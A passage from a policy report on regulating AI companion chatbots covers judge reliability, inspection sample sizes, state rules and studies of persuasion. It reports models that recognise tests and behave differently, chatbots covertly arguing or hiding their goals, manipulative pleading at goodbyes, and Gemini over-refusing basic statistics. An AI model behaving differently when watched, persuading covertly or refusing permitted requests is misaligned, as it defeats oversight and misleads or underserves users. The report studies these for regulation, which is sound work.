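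The AI judge also makes mistakes. When Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had it assess the same 240 conversations three times, it gave the same verdict every time on only 82.5% of them. It agreed with the majority of human experts on 83.3% of the conversations that several experts had reviewed. The experts often disagreed with each other, and on one behaviour two experts reached the same verdict only 44% of the time. A company could fairly object to a fine based on a standard that experts apply so differently.

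The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models tested, and it and Terra took the top two places. Those rankings may be deserved, but a regulator should use a judge from a company that is not being tested. Models can also sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, which is a good reason to give the regulator the FTC's power to pose as an ordinary customer.

### How many conversations are enough

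Suppose a chatbot breaks a rule in a share *p* of sessions, and each session is independent of the others. The chance that *n* test sessions all come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the violation rate at which a clean run that long would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. An inspector therefore needs about 300 clean sessions to support a claim that the rate is below 1%.

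| Clean sessions, with no violations | 95% upper bound on the violation rate | Violations per million sessions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

ImpactBench covers many behaviours but tests each one in only six conversations per model. Six conversations without a violation can rule out only violation rates above about 39%.

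One violation in 300 sessions raises the upper bound on the violation rate to about 1.6%. An inspector who expects an occasional failure could plan for about 475 sessions, enough to support a rate below 1% even with one violation. The inspector has to fix the number of sessions in advance, because anyone who keeps testing until the result looks good will eventually get a passing result.

The calculation's weakest assumption is that the sessions are independent. If the inspector runs 30 scenarios ten times each, the ten runs of a scenario will tend to have similar results. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, 300 sessions provide about as much information as 55 independent ones (300 ÷ 5.5), and the upper bound rises to about 5.5%. Adding scenarios would help more than repeating the same ones. If the judge misses a fifth of violations, the inspector needs 375 clean sessions instead of 300.

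A test result applies only to the chatbot version and the kinds of users tested. After a major update, the inspector has to test again.

### Colorado's attempt to define vague terms

Test sessions can't show whether a company took "reasonable measures" unless someone has defined the term. Colorado's attorney general tried to define it in August 2026, in the Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). The rules would take effect on 1 January 2027, together with the state's chatbot law. For most terms, the draft lists factors the state would consider and sets no fixed limit.

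| Term in the law | What the August draft would consider or include |
|---|---|
| "Reasonable measures" against emotional dependence in minors | Regular tests with realistic scenarios, including whether the chatbot uses loneliness or guilt to keep a child talking; whether safeguards still work after updates; how promptly the company fixes weaknesses |
| "Technically feasible measures" against sexual content for minors | Whether other companies use similar safeguards; whether the company considered changing the service substantially or not releasing it |
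| "Designed to simulate emotional companionship" | Names, avatars and backstories; memory of past chats; whether training promoted sycophancy or failed to address it |
| "Points or similar rewards" | Badges, leaderboards, login streaks, and features that users unlock by staying longer |
| A continuous interaction | One that carries on through temporary pauses and across separate chats |

The last definition covers short pauses, a gap in California's SB 243. The rewards definition is less clear because it lists login streaks, while the law bans only unpredictable rewards.

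The draft's most useful provision makes a company's test records part of its defence. But it doesn't set a minimum number of tests or an acceptable failure rate, so a company could run 30 easy sessions and claim to have tested. The listed scenarios also leave out curiosity hooks, the tactic that kept people chatting longest in the goodbye experiment. The state could set a minimum number of sessions and keep some scenarios secret so that companies can't train for them.

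Companies would also have to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, the total number of conversations, and the share of referrals that involved a real risk. Without the last two figures, the number of referrals would be hard to interpret. The state could demand the underlying records, or a demonstration, within 30 days. The August text appears to contain a mistake, since it makes the first report due on 1 July 2027 but has it cover all of 2027.

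The state published a revised draft on 6 October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that companies still have too little time. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that this phrase is also undefined. Wilson (2026) reports in *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* that parents who want a stricter law object to "technically feasible" and "reasonable measures" because such wording leaves too much to the industry.

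Connecticut's law uses a different standard, forbidding companies to offer minors a companion chatbot if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, as Tobey and colleagues explain. Under this standard, a few failures that an inspector can reproduce may matter more than the overall failure rate. It is easier to enforce but harsh on companies, because almost any model can produce almost any sentence if a user pushes hard enough.

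### Products built on another company's model

Many chatbot apps run on a model that the app's maker rents from a larger developer. The app's maker holds the standing instructions, character descriptions and settings, while the developer holds the training records. If the app's companion chatbot pleads with a girl to stay in the conversation, each company can blame the other.

An inspector can often find the source of a behavior, such as a chatbot pleading with users, by running the same scenarios in the app and on the developer's model without the app's instructions. If the pleading appears only in the app, the app's maker probably caused it. If it appears in both, the model's training is the more likely cause, although the app's maker still chose to release the product.

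The Colorado Department of Law's August draft would treat a company that licenses a chatbot to a third party as making it publicly available. The rules could therefore cover some developers as well as app makers. For software that helps make decisions about things like jobs and housing, the draft would also require a company that builds on someone else's system to obtain the developer's documentation and pass it on to its own customers. It has no matching rule for chatbots. One would be useful, particularly if it required developers to announce changes to a model, because an update can alter a companion chatbot's behaviour even when the app maker has changed nothing.

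If a model is downloadable, a regulator can test the exact version as often as needed and be sure that nobody has changed it. In the ImpactBench tests, the four downloadable models avoided harmful behaviours 40% of the time on average, compared with 62% for the six that could not be downloaded. Some of that gap may reflect the models' size rather than their openness.

Anyone who downloads a model can rewrite its instructions or retrain it, and run it on a home computer where no company controls the memory switch or the exit button. Design rules can still cover a business that offers the model to the public as an app. They can't do much about private use, though an adult who picks every setting needs less protection from a company's defaults. Teenagers who install such a model are a harder case, as are small foreign apps that ignore the rules.

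### Tools that warn the user

Users could also use their own software to monitor conversations. *AI Watchdog* is a prototype in which an animated dog sits beside the chat and barks when a separate model detects manipulation. That model is downloadable, so a later version could run on the user's device without sending private chats to another company.

The tool's warnings helped most clearly when people chose a hotel. Half of the people without the tool picked the hotel that the chatbot favoured, which had lower ratings and a higher price, compared with 13% of those who got warnings. People who had the tactics explained to them beforehand followed about 60% of all steered recommendations, compared with 72% for people without the tool. With groups of 30 people, that difference could be due to chance.

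In daily use, false alarms would soon lead most people to switch the monitor off. Each participant saw 28 replies, ten of which the researchers had scripted to be manipulative. In the group with the most effective warnings, the monitor flagged about 87% of the scripted replies but also about 23% of the others. If only 20 in 1,000 replies were manipulative in ordinary use, the monitor would, at the same error rates, flag 17 of them and about 220 harmless ones.

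A regulator could still use the alarms as leads, since users rarely notice flattery and so rarely complain about it. Someone who received a suspicious reply could send it in, and an inspector could then give the message that prompted it to the saved version of the chatbot 300 times.

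## Where output rules do better and where they fail

If a teenager tells a chatbot that she wants to die, the chatbot's next reply matters more than its exit button or memory settings. Lawmakers have mostly used output rules to address such situations. Three kinds recur in the bills that Gluck and Fryc (2026) catalogue in *Common Chatbot Provisions*: bans on certain content, duties to detect suicidal users and refer them to help, and limits on posing as a licensed professional.

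### Crisis referrals, sexual content and licence claims

All twelve state laws that Tobey and colleagues reviewed require a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service. A company usually can't offer the chatbot without such a protocol. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require a further response to users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. In Oregon, if someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after getting a hotline number, the chatbot's response must follow clinical best practice.

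Ten of the twelve laws add requirements to protect minors, which generally include reasonable measures to block sexually explicit content. Such content is easier to define than flattery, and an inspector can sometimes find a problem without testing any chats. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the guidelines were genuine and removed those passages.

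Several of the laws also forbid chatbots from presenting themselves as mental health professionals. Colorado extends the ban to other licensed occupations, including dietitians and attorneys. In May 2026, Pennsylvania announced a lawsuit accusing Character.AI of falsely labelling a chatbot as a licensed mental health professional, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF.

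An output rule suits licence claims well because they are plain statements of fact, and an inspector can test for them by asking a hundred characters whether they are licensed. But even with the claim banned, a character with a doctor's name and a calm manner can give the same advice, and users may trust it just as much. Utah's law on mental health chatbots also covers how companies build them. ITIF praises its provisions on involving licensed therapists in development and on testing whether the chatbot's replies pose more risk than a human therapist would.

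### What Connecticut's law says

A small change in wording can turn an output rule from a safety standard into a ban. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (May 2026) warned that Connecticut's bill might in effect ban chatbots for under-18s, because it tests whether a chatbot foreseeably "is capable of" certain harms. California's governor vetoed a bill in 2025 over a similar concern.

Tobey and colleagues still attributed this test to Connecticut in September, but the signed law does not contain it. An amendment in the General Assembly replaced the bill's entire text, which may explain the confusion. Connecticut enacted the law on 27 May, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law* (2026), and its chatbot sections take effect on 1 January 2027.

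The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) lets a company offer an AI companion to someone it has reason to believe is a minor only if the company has measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the harms the act lists. A few harmful replies will therefore not prove a violation by themselves, even if an inspector can reproduce them. The attorney general, who alone can enforce these sections, will have to show that the company's safeguards fell below industry standards. The chatbot sections do not define those standards, so a poor safeguard may comply if every company's safeguards are poor.

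Besides dangerous advice, the list includes romantic interaction and much the same manipulative techniques as Washington's law, such as statements designed to discourage users from taking a break. That item might cover the "one more thing" reply, which New York's list probably doesn't, but the state would have to show that the company or its chatbot used the technique intending to prolong the chat.

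For users of any age, the law requires "evidence-based methods" to detect statements "clearly indicating" a risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* (2026) points out that the law does not define "evidence-based methods". The word "clearly" also narrows the duty, so a teenager who writes that she is giving away her belongings might not trigger it.

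### How chatbots respond to suicidal users

In 2025 Ryan McBain and colleagues tested whether chatbots could judge suicide risk. They asked 13 clinical experts to rate the danger of answering 30 questions about suicide, then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times. None of the three directly answered the most dangerous questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest ones. For the questions in between, the level of risk made no significant difference to whether the chatbots answered.

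Gemini was much less likely to answer than the other two, and it sometimes refused even requests for basic statistics. Such over-blocking is the main drawback of a strict output rule. It can deny answers to a worried friend or a student as well as to someone in danger.

Output rules also work better for single questions than for long conversations. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of its safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. The chatbot might correctly suggest a hotline at the first mention of suicide, the company wrote, but eventually give an answer that broke its own rules. Later that year, Common Sense Media and clinicians at Stanford reported that four leading chatbots also often missed warning signs that a teenager revealed gradually.

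Long conversations would be a problem even if the safeguards never weakened. Suppose a safeguard works on 99% of dangerous messages, and each message is independent of the others. The chance of at least one failure in *n* messages is

1 − 0.99^*n*,

which is about 10% after ten messages and 63% after a hundred. A crisis rule that judges replies one at a time can therefore miss the risk to the people who talk to a chatbot most.

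A referral may also achieve little. In the Raine case, OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times. If so, the chatbot repeatedly did what a basic referral law requires, and the conversations continued. Oregon addresses this problem by requiring a further response, but this depends on clinicians knowing what a chatbot should do next.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, then more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It also reported that an updated model met its standards in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose both the conversations and the standards, and JCOTS notes that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing. Companies have since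 replaced the models in all of these tests, so the exact rates are out of date.

False alarms are hard to avoid because these conversations are rare. Suppose a detector monitors a million users, of whom 1,500 are at risk, and that it catches 95% of those at risk and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 1,425 people at risk and 9,985 others, so seven out of eight alarms will be false.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what it triggers. An unnecessary hotline number wastes a few seconds of a user's time. Ending the conversation could do more harm if she has no one else to talk to, and ITIF cites a study in which one in eight adolescents used chatbots for mental health advice. ITIF opposes many restrictions on chatbots but supports crisis referrals. It warns that vaguer duties to prevent harm would lead companies to block useful material on suicide, eating disorders and sexuality.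 Gemini's refusals are an example of such caution, even if no law of this kind caused them.

### Political persuasion

Political arguments are harder for either kind of rule to address. A chatbot can change someone's mind with points that are lawful, relevant and true, without relying on any button or setting. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) treats this kind of influence as persuasion rather than manipulation. A rule against manipulative design would not cover it.

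In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how far such arguments can move people. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, prepared for weeks and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table compares each group's effect with that of a non-political chat.

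| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

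A cap on length and speed would be a true design rule because it would apply to every topic. In the experiment, such a cap reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points, or roughly 30%. But the capped AI still persuaded people as well as the best-prepared humans did, and a general cap would also cut short useful answers about tax or medicines.

The AI also increased charitable giving in a separate experiment, where participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a control chat, while talking to professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on a new donation decision was undetectable after about four and a half months.

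Requiring chatbots to be accurate seems like an obvious remedy because users can't check claims themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and that participants could barely tell which persuaders made things up. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this remedy in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans talked with an AI that argued for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI could substantially raise or lower belief, but telling it to give only accurate information sharply reduced its power to promote conspiracies.

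That limit probably works because few true facts support a false theory. A chatbot arguing about rent control could obey the same instruction and still present only the facts that favour one position. An accuracy rule would therefore restrict lies but not one-sidedness. In the United States, a legal duty of political accuracy would also face severe free speech objections.

### Covert argument over eight weeks

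Experiments like these pay people to sit through an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested something closer to everyday use with 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

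Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Simon similarly argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees no evidence that the laboratory results have carried over to the real world.

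The covert chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, which may have been rare, so the experiment doesn't show that a hidden argument is weaker than an open one of the same length. Even a small average shift could matter if one company caused it in a very large number of users, particularly before a close election.

Still, the result makes hidden political influence a less urgent reason for design rules than hidden charges or pressure to keep chatting. A narrow rule requiring companies to disclose any standing instruction to change users' opinions may be worthwhile anyway, because it would cost honest companies little. It would apply to every topic, and an inspector could check compliance by reading the instructions, but it would miss a bias that the model acquired in training.

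### Disclosing the purpose

A notice that reveals what a chatbot is trying to do reduces its persuasive effect much more than one that reveals only that it is a chatbot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to an AI that promoted a policy on behalf of a campaign. The AI moved opinion by 12.6 points without any notice and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. In a third group, which also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its goal, opinion moved by only 6.3 points.

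The plain label added no information, since at least 98% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI. The EU's disclosure duty under Article 50 requires only this weaker notice. But the stronger notice revealed a deliberate attempt at concealment, which may have put people off more than an ordinary statement of purpose would. Its effect could also wear off with repetition, and it depends on the company telling the truth. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

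Telling people that they are talking to an AI might even make the AI more persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which everyone talked to an AI, but some participants believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw little point in trying to persuade software.

General warnings show more promise. In two studies with 3,208 people, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that telling people that chatbots can be prompted to persuade made them harder to sway. But warnings can also protect mistaken beliefs. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT discuss an economic misconception with each of 2,144 Americans who held one. A message that the model was biased against their party cut the persuasive effect of its corrections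 by 28%.

Disclosure did less to protect shoppers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were sponsored. If people had no reason to favour those books, about 20% would have picked one. When the chatbot was instructed to promote them, 61.2% did. Even with an advance warning and a "Sponsored" label, the chatbot's promotion worked substantially better than merely placing sponsored books among the results. Forbidding companies to instruct a chatbot to push sponsored products would address the cause more directly than a label.

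### Design rules and output rules compared

None of these experiments compared the same harm in two groups, one using a chatbot built under a design rule and the other using a chatbot under an output rule. The ratings below therefore compare separate bodies of evidence and involve some judgement.

| Harm | Stronger instrument | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted purchases or data sharing | Design rules on buttons, defaults and consent | Strong for screens, with randomised experiments and enforcement cases. Weaker for sales talk inside a chat, where a label did not remove the effect. |
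| Prolonged use | Design rules that limit time or end a chat on request, with an output rule for pressure at typed goodbyes | Moderate. Experiments show that a chatbot's wording prolongs sessions, even with a clear exit button. The case for time limits is mostly indirect. |
| Emotional dependence | Design rules on training goals and memory, by a small margin, because dependence can build up through replies that are each harmless | Weak. Most findings are correlations, and restrictions can hurt people who benefit. |
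| Trust in wrong answers | Design rules, especially tests for sycophancy before release | Moderate. Instructions and source links can help, but friction and uncertainty displays often leave overall accuracy unchanged. |
| Dangerous advice | Output rules, with checks on long conversations | Moderate that chatbots can refuse the most dangerous requests. Weak that crisis referrals prevent harm. |
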